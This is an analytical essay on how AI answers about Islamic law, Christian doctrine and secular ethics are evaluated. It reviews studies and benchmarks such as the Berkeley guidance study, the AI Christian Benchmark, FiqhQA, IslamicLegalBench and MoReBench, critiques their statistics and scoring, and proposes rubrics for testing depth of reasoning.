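Finally, researchers should keep every judge's score. Suppose four judges, one from each Sunni school, rate how well an answer represents their own school. An answer that states the Hanafi rule as the rule of Islam might get 4, 1, 1 and 1, while a vague answer gets 2, 2, 2 and 1. Both average 1.75, but the first answer needs the other three schools added and the second needs rewriting. If judges discuss their differences afterwards, the report should also include their scores from before the discussion.

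### The Berkeley study of Islamic guidance

Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used much of this procedure in *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance*. Sixty Muslim Americans asked ChatGPT religious questions and rated the answers. Four experts formally trained in traditional Islamic scholarship, some of whom also had pastoral experience, independently rated the same answers.

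Experts sorted the questions into three groups after the rating was finished, so the labels could not influence the ratings. Neutral questions asked for information, such as whether Islam forbids believing in horoscopes. Taboo questions were also informational in tone but concerned subjects such as sex, menstruation or drugs. Vulnerable questions expressed distress or had serious personal stakes, such as one from a person with urinary incontinence who asked whether God could still love them.

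| | Neutral | Taboo | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: accurate | 92% | 71% | 53% |
| Experts: trustworthy | 88% | 69% | 55% |
| Experts: useful | 91% | 72% | 64% |
| Experts: complete | 84% | 57% | 40% |
| Experts: clear | 89% | 75% | 60% |
| At least one expert wanted improvement | 74% | 94% | 96% |
| At least two experts wanted improvement | 42% | 78% | 87% |
| The user wanted improvement | 37% | 33% | 26% |

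By contrast, the users rated the answers to vulnerable questions higher than the other two groups on every quality, and asked for improvement least often.

The paper gives the counts as 18 neutral, 19 taboo and 23 vulnerable questions, but the first two appear to be swapped. The unrounded accuracy figure for neutral questions, 92.11%, equals 70 out of 76 ratings, and four experts rating 19 questions would produce 76 ratings. For taboo questions, 70.83% equals 51 out of 72, which matches four experts rating 18 questions. The paper's table of participants also lists 19 people with neutral questions and 18 with taboo ones.

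These percentages are therefore shares of individual ratings, and the samples are small. The four ratings of one answer are related, so treating each question as a single observation is safest. On that basis, the 39-point difference in accuracy between neutral and vulnerable questions has a margin of error of roughly 24 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The 21-point difference between neutral and taboo questions has a similar margin and could be due to chance.

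The rule for combining the experts' verdicts also affects the results. The researchers report a majority verdict when at least two of the four experts flag an answer, although two is only half. Among the answers to neutral questions, 14 were flagged by at least one expert, but only eight were flagged by at least two. Depending on which count they use, readers could conclude that most of these answers had problems or that most were fine.

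### Errors that users did not notice

Many of the errors came from not reporting disagreement between schools. One user asked whether she could have an abortion without telling her husband. ChatGPT told her that Islam permits abortion for any reason in the first 120 days and does not explicitly require her to tell him. The experts objected that the 120-day rule belongs to one school and that the answer left out a husband's rights over reproduction. The user liked that the answer was gentle and had not shamed her. On the rubric above, the answer would score at most 2 for fidelity because it presented one school's rule as the rule of Islam.

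In another case, a user asked whether Islam required her to wear hijab. ChatGPT emphasised personal choice and suggested that scholars disagree. She found the answer comforting. The experts said that classical jurists regard hijab as an obligation, and one called the answer "watered down". That expert wanted a reply that stated the obligation and explained it with context and wisdom, rather than a harsher one.

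An answer can also lead a user to abandon a correct belief. One person asked what to do after a dog's saliva had touched their hand. ChatGPT said to wash it once and repeat wudu, the ritual washing before prayer. The user had learned to wash seven times and decided that what they had learned must be wrong. But the experts considered the user's version closer to established rulings, and one explained that most schools do not require a new wudu in this case.

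Users ask because they do not know the answer, so they understandably miss errors. Their satisfaction is useful evidence about tone and clarity, but it cannot replace a measure of fidelity, particularly when they are upset.

### Agreement between experts, users and an AI judge

The researchers then asked an AI judge to assess the same 60 answers without showing it the experts' ratings. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judge and the experts agreed on which answers needed improvement, counting an answer as flagged by the experts if at least two of them had flagged it.

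| | Neutral | Taboo | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge and experts | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| AI judge and users | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Experts and users | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The AI judge agreed with the experts much more than the users did. The users' low kappas are easy to misread, however. Users flagged six of the 23 vulnerable answers, and the experts flagged 20. With those totals, a kappa of 0.10 is the highest possible value, and it occurs only if the experts also flagged all six of the answers that users flagged. So the users were right whenever they complained, by the experts' standard. They simply missed 14 other answers. (The kappas between experts and users for the neutral and taboo groups do not match any whole number of agreements, given the published flag rates, so there may be a small error in them.)

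The AI judge's kappa of 0.64 on vulnerable questions is fragile because the experts passed only three of those answers. Suppose the AI judge had also passed three. If two of them matched the experts' three, kappa would be 0.62, and if only one matched, it would be 0.23. A single answer can therefore change the result from good agreement to poor. Alam and colleagues treat the AI judge as an aid to large-scale analysis, not a replacement for experts, who caught several errors it missed.

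### The Reddit questions and neutral rewording

A vulnerable question might get a worse answer because of how the user wrote it, or because the subject is harder. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers collected 264 questions from anonymous or throwaway Reddit accounts, of which 52 were neutral, 84 taboo and 128 vulnerable. They rewrote each taboo and vulnerable question to remove personal details and emotion but keep the underlying issue. GPT-5 answered both versions, and the AI judge scored the answers.

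The judge preferred the answer to the neutral version in 138 pairs and the answer to the original in 49, with 25 ties. (The paper's total for the originals is 48, but its two groups add up to 49.) The share of answers rated accurate rose from 68% to 80%, and the share rated complete from 54% to 67%.

| | Original needed improvement | Neutral version needed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 70% | 61% |
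| Vulnerable | 81% | 68% |

Rewording the vulnerable questions therefore reduced the share of answers that needed improvement by about 13 percentage points, to 68%. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the subject or the model's knowledge of it. Even the 13-point reduction may overstate the effect of emotion, because a question without personal details also gives the model less to address. "Does incontinence prevent prayer?" is easier to answer completely than the same question from someone who also believes that God is angry with them.

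Two of the experts checked answers to 66 of the Reddit questions without knowing that the wording of the prompts varied. They also preferred the answers to the neutral versions, but only slightly, and they often considered neither answer acceptable. The AI judge had favored the right answers overall but probably overstated the improvement.

### Users' preferences in the earlier study

The 60 questions and their ratings came from *Blind Faith?* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, so the two papers are not independent evidence about experts and users. *Blind Faith?* also compared ChatGPT's answers with scholars' answers. Users preferred the AI's answers 81.3% of the time when they did not know who had written them, according to a summary of the paper by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. The users had said they distrusted AI for religious guidance, but in the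 blind comparison they rated its trustworthiness about the same as the scholars'.

OwnYourAI attributes the preference to clarity, detail and emotional appeal. Scholars sometimes used traditional terms that readers found difficult, but they almost always cited religious sources, which the AI rarely did. A developer who trained a model on such preferences could make its answers more popular without making them more faithful to Islamic law.

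### The AI Christian Benchmark

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, also relied on expert judges for its *AI Christian Benchmark*, first published in September 2025. Its researchers gave the free versions of seven popular AI systems seven of the questions about Christianity that people had most often typed into Google: who Jesus is, what the gospel is, whether God exists, why God allows suffering, whether Jesus rose from the dead, whether he was a real person, and whether the Bible is reliable. Seven Christian scholars edited the rubrics and graded the answers by hand.

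A score of 65 or more out of 100 meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected The Gospel Coalition's founding documents and historic Protestant confessions.

The executive summary of Graham's *AI Christian Benchmark* gives overall scores of 64 for DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity, 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 59 for GPT-4o, 52 for Grok 4, 50 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 40 for Meta's Llama. So on average, none of the seven reached the level of the Nicene Creed, although the full report describes the answers from DeepSeek and Perplexity as broadly consistent with it. The seven systems averaged 66 on the question about the gospel and no more than 57 on any other question.

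Graham also sorted the systems by where their answers led the reader. In the 2025 report, two led readers toward Christianity, three led them away, and two presented all sides. The slides for his July 2026 talk, published by the G20 Interfaith Forum, list two toward, two away and three pluralist. The tests were the same, so one system must have changed category. Claude 4 Sonnet seems the most likely, because the 2025 report lists it among those that led readers away but also describes its answers as a less thorough version of the all-sides approach. The boundary between the two categories evidently depends on judgement.

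### The 2026 edition

*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French version of the second edition, expands the test to 46 models and adds sections on ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. Wadsworth reports that the ethics section contains 100 scenarios based on the Ten Commandments.

The researchers' first finding was that answers scored higher on ethics when the prompt named Christianity. They asked questions, such as whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully agrees to it, with and without the words "in Christianity" or "according to Christianity". The mean ethics score was 3.9 out of 5 with those words and 2.3 without them.

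The lower figure is weak evidence of how well the models understand Christian ethics, because the question did not ask about it. A utilitarian might reply that the answer depends on whether anyone is harmed, and a Christian panel would give that reply a low score however well it represented utilitarianism. Graham and Noble accept this point and say they do not expect Christian answers to ethical questions unless the user requests them. The 3.9 comes closer to measuring fidelity. The remaining 1.1 points could come from errors, hedging or differences between the judges' ethics and those of other Christians. Scores also varied greatly from one commandment to another, which the average does not show.

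The models scored very highly on multiple-choice questions about the Bible and did better than people. This result and the effect of naming Christianity suggest that the low scores on the other tests are not mainly caused by ignorance of basic facts.

The finding about Chinese models changed between editions. In 2025 DeepSeek R1 shared the top score, and Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* called its result the study's biggest surprise. In December 2025 models from DeepSeek and Alibaba also ranked in the top six on a different test, by the American company Gloo, according to The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models in Christian values* (2025). By October 2026 Graham and Noble found that Chinese models no longer outperformed Silicon Valley's on theological reliability.

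The original finding rested on only seven questions and one Chinese system, and DeepSeek's lead over Perplexity disappeared when the scores were rounded. The report lists the model as DeepSeek R1 (0528 Qwen3 8B), a small model that DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's models on R1's output. The Gospel Coalition suggested that DeepSeek did well because people had intervened less in its religious answers, but also that Chinese censorship might explain its low scores on God's existence and the Bible. Together, these explanations would fit almost any result. The 2026 result does not show that Chinese models became worse, since American ones may have improved.

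### Agreement with a school and accurate description

A panel can score how accurately an answer describes a belief, or how much the answer agrees with it. The 2025 benchmark mostly measured agreement. The Gospel Coalition states that every platform can score 100 out of 100 if the user asks for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed. If so, a score of 40 or 64 reflects a system's default answers, not its knowledge. The Gospel Coalition considers Gemini's answers fairly consistent with the creed, but objects that presenting them alongside other views would probably not lead anyone to Christianity. That objection doesn't concern how accurately the answers describe Christianity.

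The thresholds also favour Protestantism. Catholics and Protestants disagree about justification, or how God makes sinners righteous. An answer that explained the Catholic doctrine without error could satisfy the Nicene Creed and still score below 80, because the higher standard follows Protestant confessions. None of the published biographies of The Gospel Coalition's seven scholars mentions a post at a Catholic or Eastern Orthodox institution, although the organisation calls the group diverse and its members work in different fields.

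An atheist organisation could run the same test with judges who gave high marks for doubt about the resurrection and low marks for confidence in it. Llama might then come first and DeepSeek last. Neither ranking would show which model described Christianity or atheism more accurately.

Tests of Islamic answers have a similar problem. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes IslamTrust, which scores models' professed values against consensus Sunni principles. The best model scored 66.5%, but this score measures agreement, and a model could describe those principles correctly without professing them.

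The Berkeley study comes closer to measuring accuracy, because its users wanted to know what Islam teaches, but it still required a decision about what counts as Islam. Alam and colleagues told their AI judge to act as an orthodox Sunni scholar and to avoid "modernist" interpretations. Yet some of the Reddit questions came from a forum for progressive Muslims, whose members may have wanted answers that the judge would mark as wrong. The judge could also mark down a Shia ruling.

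In one of the 60 original questions, a user asked whether a woman may lead a man in prayer. ChatGPT replied that it may be permissible in some cases, citing a disputed report about a woman named Umm Waraqah. All the experts called this misleading, because the four Sunni schools do not allow women to lead mixed congregations. The answer did give a false impression of Islamic law, but some Muslims defend the practice, including the scholar Amina Wadud, who led a mixed congregation in New York in 2005. To score 4 for fidelity, an answer would have to state the four schools' rule and briefly mention the dissent, but a panel trained only in classical law may not require it to mention the dissent.

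Researchers can include a few test answers to check whether a panel is scoring fidelity. One answer states that Jesus rose from the dead, and another, otherwise identical, states that Christians believe he did. If the panel gives the first a higher score for fidelity, it is rewarding agreement. A third answer describes a rival school in words that school's own experts have approved. If the panel gives it a low score for fidelity to that school, it is judging the answer by the panel's own doctrine. For a Kantian panel, the first answer could state that lying is always wrong, the second could state that Kant thought so, and the third could explain utilitarianism.

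It also helps to ask each judge separately whether the answer correctly states the school's position and whether the judge agrees with that position. Judges who can record their disagreement elsewhere have less reason to express it through the fidelity score.

### Principled pluralism

In response to the charge that they want models to promote Christianity, the organisers of the AI Christian Benchmark say that no religion should get preferential treatment and that each should be able to present itself at its best. Graham calls this approach principled pluralism and explains it in The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*.

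Graham compares three ways for a model to answer whether Jesus rose from the dead. In the true/false approach, the model decides whether the claim is true. Graham warns Christians who like this idea that a model willing to endorse the resurrection might also endorse Muhammad or Joseph Smith as a prophet. In the pluralist approach, the model summarises what Christians, Muslims, Jews and sceptics each think. Graham objects that this makes every account too short and implies that all of them are equally strong. Wadsworth reports that Graham told the July 2026 webinar that each tradition usually gets 75 to 125 words, and that this gave "the illusion of religious literacy without the reality."

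Under principled pluralism, the model first says it will answer from the perspective of historic Christianity. It then gives, in several hundred words, the arguments Christians share, including their replies to sceptics. It ends by offering to present another religion's view or a sceptical one. Graham would restrict this format to basic questions on which a tradition broadly agrees. Where its members disagree, the model would summarise their different views.

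Presenting a single tradition's view works well when a user wants a description. The opening sentence identifies whose view follows, so the model can give a strong account of the resurrection without endorsing it, and a panel can score how faithful and charitable that account is. The longer format also allows more depth. Smaller traditions would benefit most, because answers that cover all sides often leave them out.

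Answering from within one tradition works less well when the question does not belong to only one. "Who is Jesus?" is also a question about Islam, which honours him as a prophet, and "Does God exist?" belongs to every theistic religion and to atheism. If a model answers the second question as a Christian because most people who ask it are Christians, the user reads the Christian case first only because of its popularity. A user who asks whether the resurrection happened also reads the Christian reply to sceptics before any sceptic's argument, and may never ask for the other side. When a user wants the positions weighed, this treats one more charitably than the others.

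The benchmark's scoring does not quite fit the proposal either. Principled pluralism covers what nearly all Christians accept, which corresponds roughly to the threshold of 65. An answer that followed principled pluralism exactly would have no reason to include the distinctively Protestant content the scale requires for an 80.

The same format could work for secular schools of thought. If a user asks whether it is always wrong to break a promise "in utilitarianism", a model could give the full utilitarian case, answer the usual objections and then offer a Kantian view. Graham's proposal includes sceptics only as an alternative that the user can request at the end, so extending it this way would mean adding humanism and the other secular positions to the list of traditions that a model can present first.

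### No secular panel

None of these studies used a panel of atheists, humanists or secular philosophers to score models' answers about the panelists' own positions. The consortium behind the conversion study also has no secular member. Baylor University lists its members as Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva.

Christian and Muslim experts have documented errors and omissions in models' answers about their religions, but no comparable scores show whether models represent humanism any better. Models' default advice often omits religion, but that doesn't mean they represent humanism well, since the same advice can also leave out humanist consolations, such as the thought that the dead live on in the people they influenced.

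A small first secular panel of four humanist pastoral carers and four philosophers who defend humanism could score 40 answers. The panel could use questions such as whether people can be good without God, what gives life meaning if it ends at death, and how to mourn without belief in an afterlife, chosen to be about as difficult as the popular Christian ones. The same judges should score answers written by humanists, because humanists disagree among themselves and may be hard to please.

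## Testing the depth of religious and secular arguments

An answer can describe a position accurately and charitably but only recite its conclusions. To measure depth, researchers have to ask for the steps that lead from a source to a conclusion, or ask about a case the source does not mention.

### Five kinds of question

The table lists five kinds of question in rough order of difficulty. The examples concern utilitarianism and Shafi'i law, one of the four main Sunni schools of law.

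| Test | Shafi'i law | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of doctrine | Did Muhammad ever say the funeral prayer for someone who had died far away? | What did Jeremy Bentham consider good in itself? |
| Attribution to the right school | Which schools prescribe that prayer when the body is elsewhere? | Which utilitarian ranked some pleasures above others in quality? |
| Derivation by the school's own rules | How do Shafi'is get from what Muhammad did to a rule for everyone? | How does Bentham get from pleasure and pain to duties towards animals? |
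| New case | May mourners abroad join a funeral prayer by video link? | May a doctor hide a tiny risk that would terrify the patient? |
| Reply to the best objection | Why is there no record of Muhammad doing the same for other companions who died abroad? | Would the theory permit framing an innocent man to prevent a riot? |

The funeral prayer is an example from FiqhQA, a dataset that Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sacred or Synthetic?*. Muhammad prayed for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia, who had died in his own country. Hanafis and Malikis regard this as a special privilege of the Prophet and do not prescribe the prayer for anyone else. Shafi'is and Hanbalis do prescribe it, because they think a claim of special privilege needs evidence. The schools accept the same report but disagree about who has the burden of proof. A model could memorise all four rulings without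 learning this, and would then have nothing to reason from if asked about the video link.

Most published tests cover recall and attribution because those answers are easy to check against a book. Models now do very well on the simplest of these questions. The best open-weight models correctly answer more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about Buddhist history, and the models Graham and Noble tested outscored people on questions about the Bible.

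### FiqhQA

Atif and colleagues based 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce on the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the positions of the four schools side by side. Each question has one reference answer per school in both English and Arabic, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and native Arabic speakers checked them. GPT-4o also judged whether each model's answer was fully correct, partly correct or wrong, although it was one of the six models tested.

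The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models. Fanar is an Arabic-English model from Qatar.

| | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 17 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
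| Fanar, Arabic | 23 | 31 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

In English, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. With 120 questions per school, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini had a gap of 16 points by the researchers' own figures, although they say it did not share the disparity. They suspect that the web contains more Hanafi material. The reference answers may also have contributed, because the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries. If the Hanafi references contain fewer errors, a correct Hanafi answer is more likely to match its reference.

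All six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, the language of the original encyclopedia, than in English. GPT-4o's partly correct answers rose from 38% in English to 53% in Arabic, while its wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. The Arabic scores are also less certain, because agreement beyond chance between GPT-4o and the human annotators was 0.68 in Arabic, compared with 0.77 in English.

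Averages like these can overstate how well a model distinguishes the schools. On the funeral prayer, two schools say yes and two say no, so a model that ignores the name of the school and always answers yes gets half marks. On a question where all four agree, it can get full marks. A stricter test of attribution would use only questions on which the schools disagree. It would count a question as correct only if all four rulings are correct, so a model that always answers yes would score zero.

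### Knowing when not to answer

Atif and colleagues also ran a tenth of the questions with a warning that the model must say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt. In English, GPT-4o never abstained and got about 45% wrong. In Arabic, Gemini abstained on 90%, answered about 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong.

Gemini's safe-looking record probably includes many abstentions on questions it could have answered correctly, because without the warning it had given fully correct answers to 26% of the Arabic questions. Fanar is a clearer case of a model whose abstentions don't match its ability to answer. Under a sterner version of the warning, it abstained on 84% of the Arabic questions and only 4% of the English ones, although its accuracy in the two languages had differed by nine points. A report on abstention should therefore give the share of questions a model answers and its accuracy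 on those, and compare both with its accuracy when it has to answer everything.

These prompts also told the models to leave out proofs from the Quran and the Sunna (the Prophet's example), which kept the answers short and easy to mark. Without those proofs, FiqhQA is a good test of whether a model attributes rulings to the right school, but it doesn't test whether the model can show how a school derives them.

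### IslamicLegalBench

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of a single religious tradition. A professor of Islamic law extracted 271 questions with answers from 38 legal texts, written over 1,200 years by jurists of seven Sunni and Shia schools. The researchers turned the questions into 718 test items of 13 types. They tested nine models, since superseded, and used OpenAI's o3 as the judge.

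The table covers eight of the 13 types and gives the percentage correct when the prompt included worked examples. The item counts include versions with a false premise.

| Task | Items | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the school a book belongs to | 49 | 92 | 90 | 73 |
| Say whether a book discusses a concept | 267 | 94 | 91 | 95 |
| Say whose opinion an author cites | 83 | 47 | 35 | 27 |
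| List the conditions of a contract or ruling | 34 | 47 | 38 | 21 |
| Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 78 | 75 | 76 |
| Apply a rule to a new case | 12 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Compare and reconcile jurists' views | 5 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Identify the legal maxim behind a ruling | 17 | 71 | 76 | 76 |

GPT-5 scored 92% on naming a book's school, but that score is a poor predictor of its results on the other tasks. DeepSeek R1 was 19 points worse than GPT-5 at naming schools but almost as good at explaining rulings. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 98% on whether a book discusses a concept and only 27% on naming the book's school. Most of the correct answers to the concept question were probably "yes", and the worked examples may have taught the model to give that answer.

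Models were worse at listing conditions than at explaining reasons, even though the researchers had rated the explanations as more difficult. Elmahjub and colleagues infer that models can generalise about legal principles but lack exact knowledge of the texts. That lack is a serious fault in law, because a contract that meets five of six conditions may be void.

Part of the gap probably comes from the marking. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every core element of the reference, which is harder for a long list than for an explanation with one or two core elements. For example, Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods delivered later, to specify six things. A model with an independent 88% chance of including each one would list all six only about 46% of the time (0.88⁶), which is close to GPT-5's score on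 such lists.

The paper's best-known figures are that GPT-5 was correct 68% of the time and hallucinated 21% of the time. Both are averages of the 13 task scores, so the task with five items counts as much as the one with 267. One more correct answer on the five-item task would raise a model's overall score by 1.5 points, and GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two. Counted by item, the published percentages imply that GPT-5 got 553 of 718 right, or 77%, and hallucinated on 17%. But 267 of those items are easy questions about whether a book discusses a concept. Without them, GPT-5 got 303 of 451 right, or 67%. The hallucination rate also includes more than invented rulings, because the researchers' rules count every wrong answer as a hallucination.

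Of the 718 items, 51 contained a false premise. In one, models were asked to list the eight things that Abu Hanifa supposedly required a *salam* contract to specify, and Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 of the 51 premises, GPT-5 challenged 42, and GPT-OSS-120B challenged seven. Such questions are a simple way to check whether a model's fluent answers are based on knowledge, and a researcher could easily write them for secular schools of thought, for example by asking why Mill thought that all pleasures were equal in quality.

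The benchmark tests derivation and new cases less thoroughly than its size suggests. GPT-5 got six of the 12 new cases right with worked examples and nine without them, but with so few items, either score is little evidence of its ability. The reference answers contain no chain of reasoning, so the researchers scored only final answers, and a model could give the right reason for a ruling from memory.

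Varying the facts of a case would make memorised answers less useful. One of the new cases asks about someone who sells a car that they only intend to buy next week. Islamic law generally forbids selling what one does not own, so a researcher could change the case so that the seller bought the car yesterday, which should change the answer, or change only the make of the car, which should not. A model that has only memorised the standard example is likely to fail one of these variants.

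### Testing AI as a rational theologian

In an earlier study, *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian*, Trepczyński (2024) judged chatbots' handling of Christian theology much more favourably. Trepczyński, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, asked whether chatbots had the skills of a theologian who uses logic and philosophical concepts. He tested several chatbots in 2023, refined the tasks after feedback from other scholars, and ran the final version in summer 2024 on ChatGPT with GPT-4o and on Gemini 1.5.

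The nine groups of tasks included interpreting biblical passages, finding faults in theological arguments, constructing arguments, linking verses to doctrines and giving guidance. For each skill, Trepczyński wrote criteria with verbs such as "analyses" or "distinguishes", so that an assessor could check whether the chatbot had met them. Harder criteria represented higher levels of skill, which drew on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating.

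ChatGPT scored 86% and Gemini 84%, and Trepczyński concluded that both had the core skills of a rational theologian. They also invented quotations from theological sources, made mistakes in logical inference, and gave different answers to a practical question about Hanafi law.

The same model, GPT-4o, gave fully correct answers to only 46% of the English questions in FiqhQA. The two tests differ in both subject and marking. Trepczyński gave credit for performing an operation, such as distinguishing the senses of a passage, whereas FiqhQA required a match with a specific ruling. A percentage for depth therefore means little unless the report also explains what earned the points. Two of Trepczyński's nine groups did not test theology directly, since they asked the chatbots to define a rational theologian and to evaluate the theological skills of language models.

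The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, though newer models still make mistakes about exact sources. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave good reasons for Islamic rulings but misreported whom an author had cited. Tests of later systems should use harder arguments and check quotations, because a score of 86% leaves little room to show improvement.

### Catholic and Protestant tests

Comparable tests of reasoning are scarce outside Islam. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), a benchmark by the evaluation institute Fide AI, covers pastoral guidance and theological triage, the sorting of doctrines by how essential they are. Tests of factual knowledge miss this skill. For example, a Protestant may know the doctrines on the date of creation and the resurrection but still reason badly by giving them equal importance.

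TrueCatholic (2026), which sells a Catholic chatbot, published a 50-question test on which its own product scored a perfect 5.00 and the runner-up, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 3.00. The product had a 2,700-line doctrinal charter to follow and its rivals had no instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the underlying models. The company also reports that all five rivals stopped answering as Catholics when a user asked for an "honest, unbiased opinion". This measures whether a model stays in a role, but a model that reasons well as a Thomist can reasonably stop when the user asks it to.

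David Wingate, of the consortium behind the conversion study, told Sinai and Synapses that the second phase of the group's work includes asking whether an answer is a good Jewish answer. A Jewish or Hindu test could follow the same steps as the funeral prayer test. The Talmud records disputes together with the reasoning on each side, and the Hindu schools of Vedanta read the same texts and disagree about whether the self is identical with ultimate reality. In both traditions, a researcher can use the same source and ask how each side reaches its conclusion.

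### Tests of secular moral argument

Secular ethics has a more thorough test of reasoning than any of the religious traditions above. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, moral philosophers wrote at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An AI judge checks the model's reasoning against these criteria, so a model gets credit for spotting a relevant consideration or explaining a trade-off, whatever conclusion it reaches.

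A further 150 cases, called MoReBench-Theory, test whether a model can reason within a named theory, with 30 cases for each of five theories: Kant's ethics, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains that self-interested people would accept. The philosophers wrote these criteria from within the assigned theory, so a utilitarian consideration earns no credit in a Kantian case, however sensible it is.

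*MoReBench* found that models favoured some theories, notably Bentham's and Kant's, and suggests that popular training methods may be the cause. Both theories are also standard in introductory courses, while Gauthier's is not. A comparison of religious and secular depth that used only Kant and Bentham for the secular side would therefore overstate how well models handle secular arguments. *MoReBench* also found that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did.

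*MoReBench* tested whether its criteria favoured one side of a dilemma by having philosophers write good arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could explain. The scores also show that good short arguments miss many of the criteria. A long, exhaustive answer can score higher than a better short one, so the paper also reports scores corrected for length.

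The criteria are also limited to what one philosopher and a reviewer thought of. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines this limitation by having Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. MoReBench's AI judge then checked whether each human criterion's main point appeared among them. This separates two explanations of a low score, not knowing about a consideration and not using it. A model that lists a consideration when asked for criteria but omits it when asked for advice knows about it.

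None of these tests scores the depth of religious and secular arguments on one scale. *FaithfulBench* (2026) comes closest because it rates a "secular sage" alongside six religious traditions, but it rates the counsel models give to believers, not the quality of an argument. Readers also cannot compare GPT-5's score on IslamicLegalBench with a score on *MoReBench*, because IslamicLegalBench scores depend on matching a reference answer, while the main *MoReBench* results depend on what a model considers in its reasoning before it answers. A fair comparison would need the same kind of criteria for religious and secular arguments.

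### One case argued twice

Suppose a dying woman asks her daughter, "Has your brother forgiven me?" He has not. May the daughter say that he has, to spare her mother pain?

Thomism and Kantian ethics suit this case because Aquinas and Kant both forbid the lie, but for different reasons, so the verdict alone is not enough to tell whether a model can accurately represent either school's reasoning.

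| Step | Points | Thomist answer | Kantian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | The lie is wrong, though usually a minor sin because it aims to help. | The lie is wrong, even out of kindness. |
| Attribution | 2 | Aquinas argues this in the *Summa Theologiae*. Some Catholics, such as Janet Smith, defend certain falsehoods. | Kant argues this in his 1797 essay on lying from philanthropy. Korsgaard defends a lie to a murderer. |
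| Derivation | 3 | Speech exists to express what the speaker thinks. Asserting the opposite misuses it, and a good aim does not make a disordered act right. | If everyone gave false comfort whenever the truth hurt, such comfort would reassure nobody, so the daughter cannot will her own policy for everyone. |
| New case | 2 | The mother has dementia and keeps asking if her dead husband is coming. Her condition does not change what an assertion is, so the daughter may change the subject but not lie. | The answer must say whether deceiving someone who can barely act on reasons still fails to respect her, and admit that Kantians may differ. |
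| Objection | 2 | "A small sin is better than her despair." Aquinas replies that one may not steal to give alms either, but one may prudently hold back the truth. | "She would want to be spared." She asked a sincere question, and deciding for her what she can bear takes the matter out of her hands. |

A shallow answer, such as "Aquinas taught that lying is always a sin" or "Kant thought we must never lie," gets 1 point. A competent answer gets 6 points for the verdict, the sources and the derivation. The derivation earns one point for stating the premise, one for applying it to this lie and one for reaching the conclusion without using a premise the school rejects. A deep answer gets all 10 points because it also handles the dementia case and answers the objection from within the school.

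Models are likely to lose that last point by borrowing reasons from another tradition. "A world full of lies would be an unhappy one" sounds Kantian but is a utilitarian argument. On Kant's view, the daughter's policy is wrong because it would defeat itself, whatever its effect on happiness. An answer that only quotes the commandment against false witness includes something Thomists accept but omits Aquinas's argument about speech.

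That argument does not appeal to revelation, so a grader who expects a religious answer to sound religious could wrongly mark it down. Kant uses a similar premise in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, that a lie opposes the natural purpose of communicating one's thoughts. A grader who knew only Kant's universal-law argument might mistake a faithful Kantian answer that uses this premise for Thomism and deduct points.

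Citing a real source is also not enough. In a case from *JaleesBench*, a user wanted to reconcile two brothers by inventing kind words from each. An Islamic assistant approved, citing a real allowance for untruths that make peace. *JaleesBench* calls this a misapplication, but that judgment is open to dispute, because the tenth-century commentator al-Khattabi understood the allowance to cover passing on kind words that nobody had said. The derivation points should depend on whether the answer states the conditions of the allowance and shows that the case meets them.

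### Whether new versions lose accuracy

A score on any of these tests applies to one version of a model, and a newer version may not do better. Deseret News reported in May 2026 that new versions of Claude and Grok seemed at first to be less accurate about faith groups than earlier ones. A researcher from CEFE-AI, the consortium behind the conversion study, called the effect significant, and the newspaper described the finding as unpublished.

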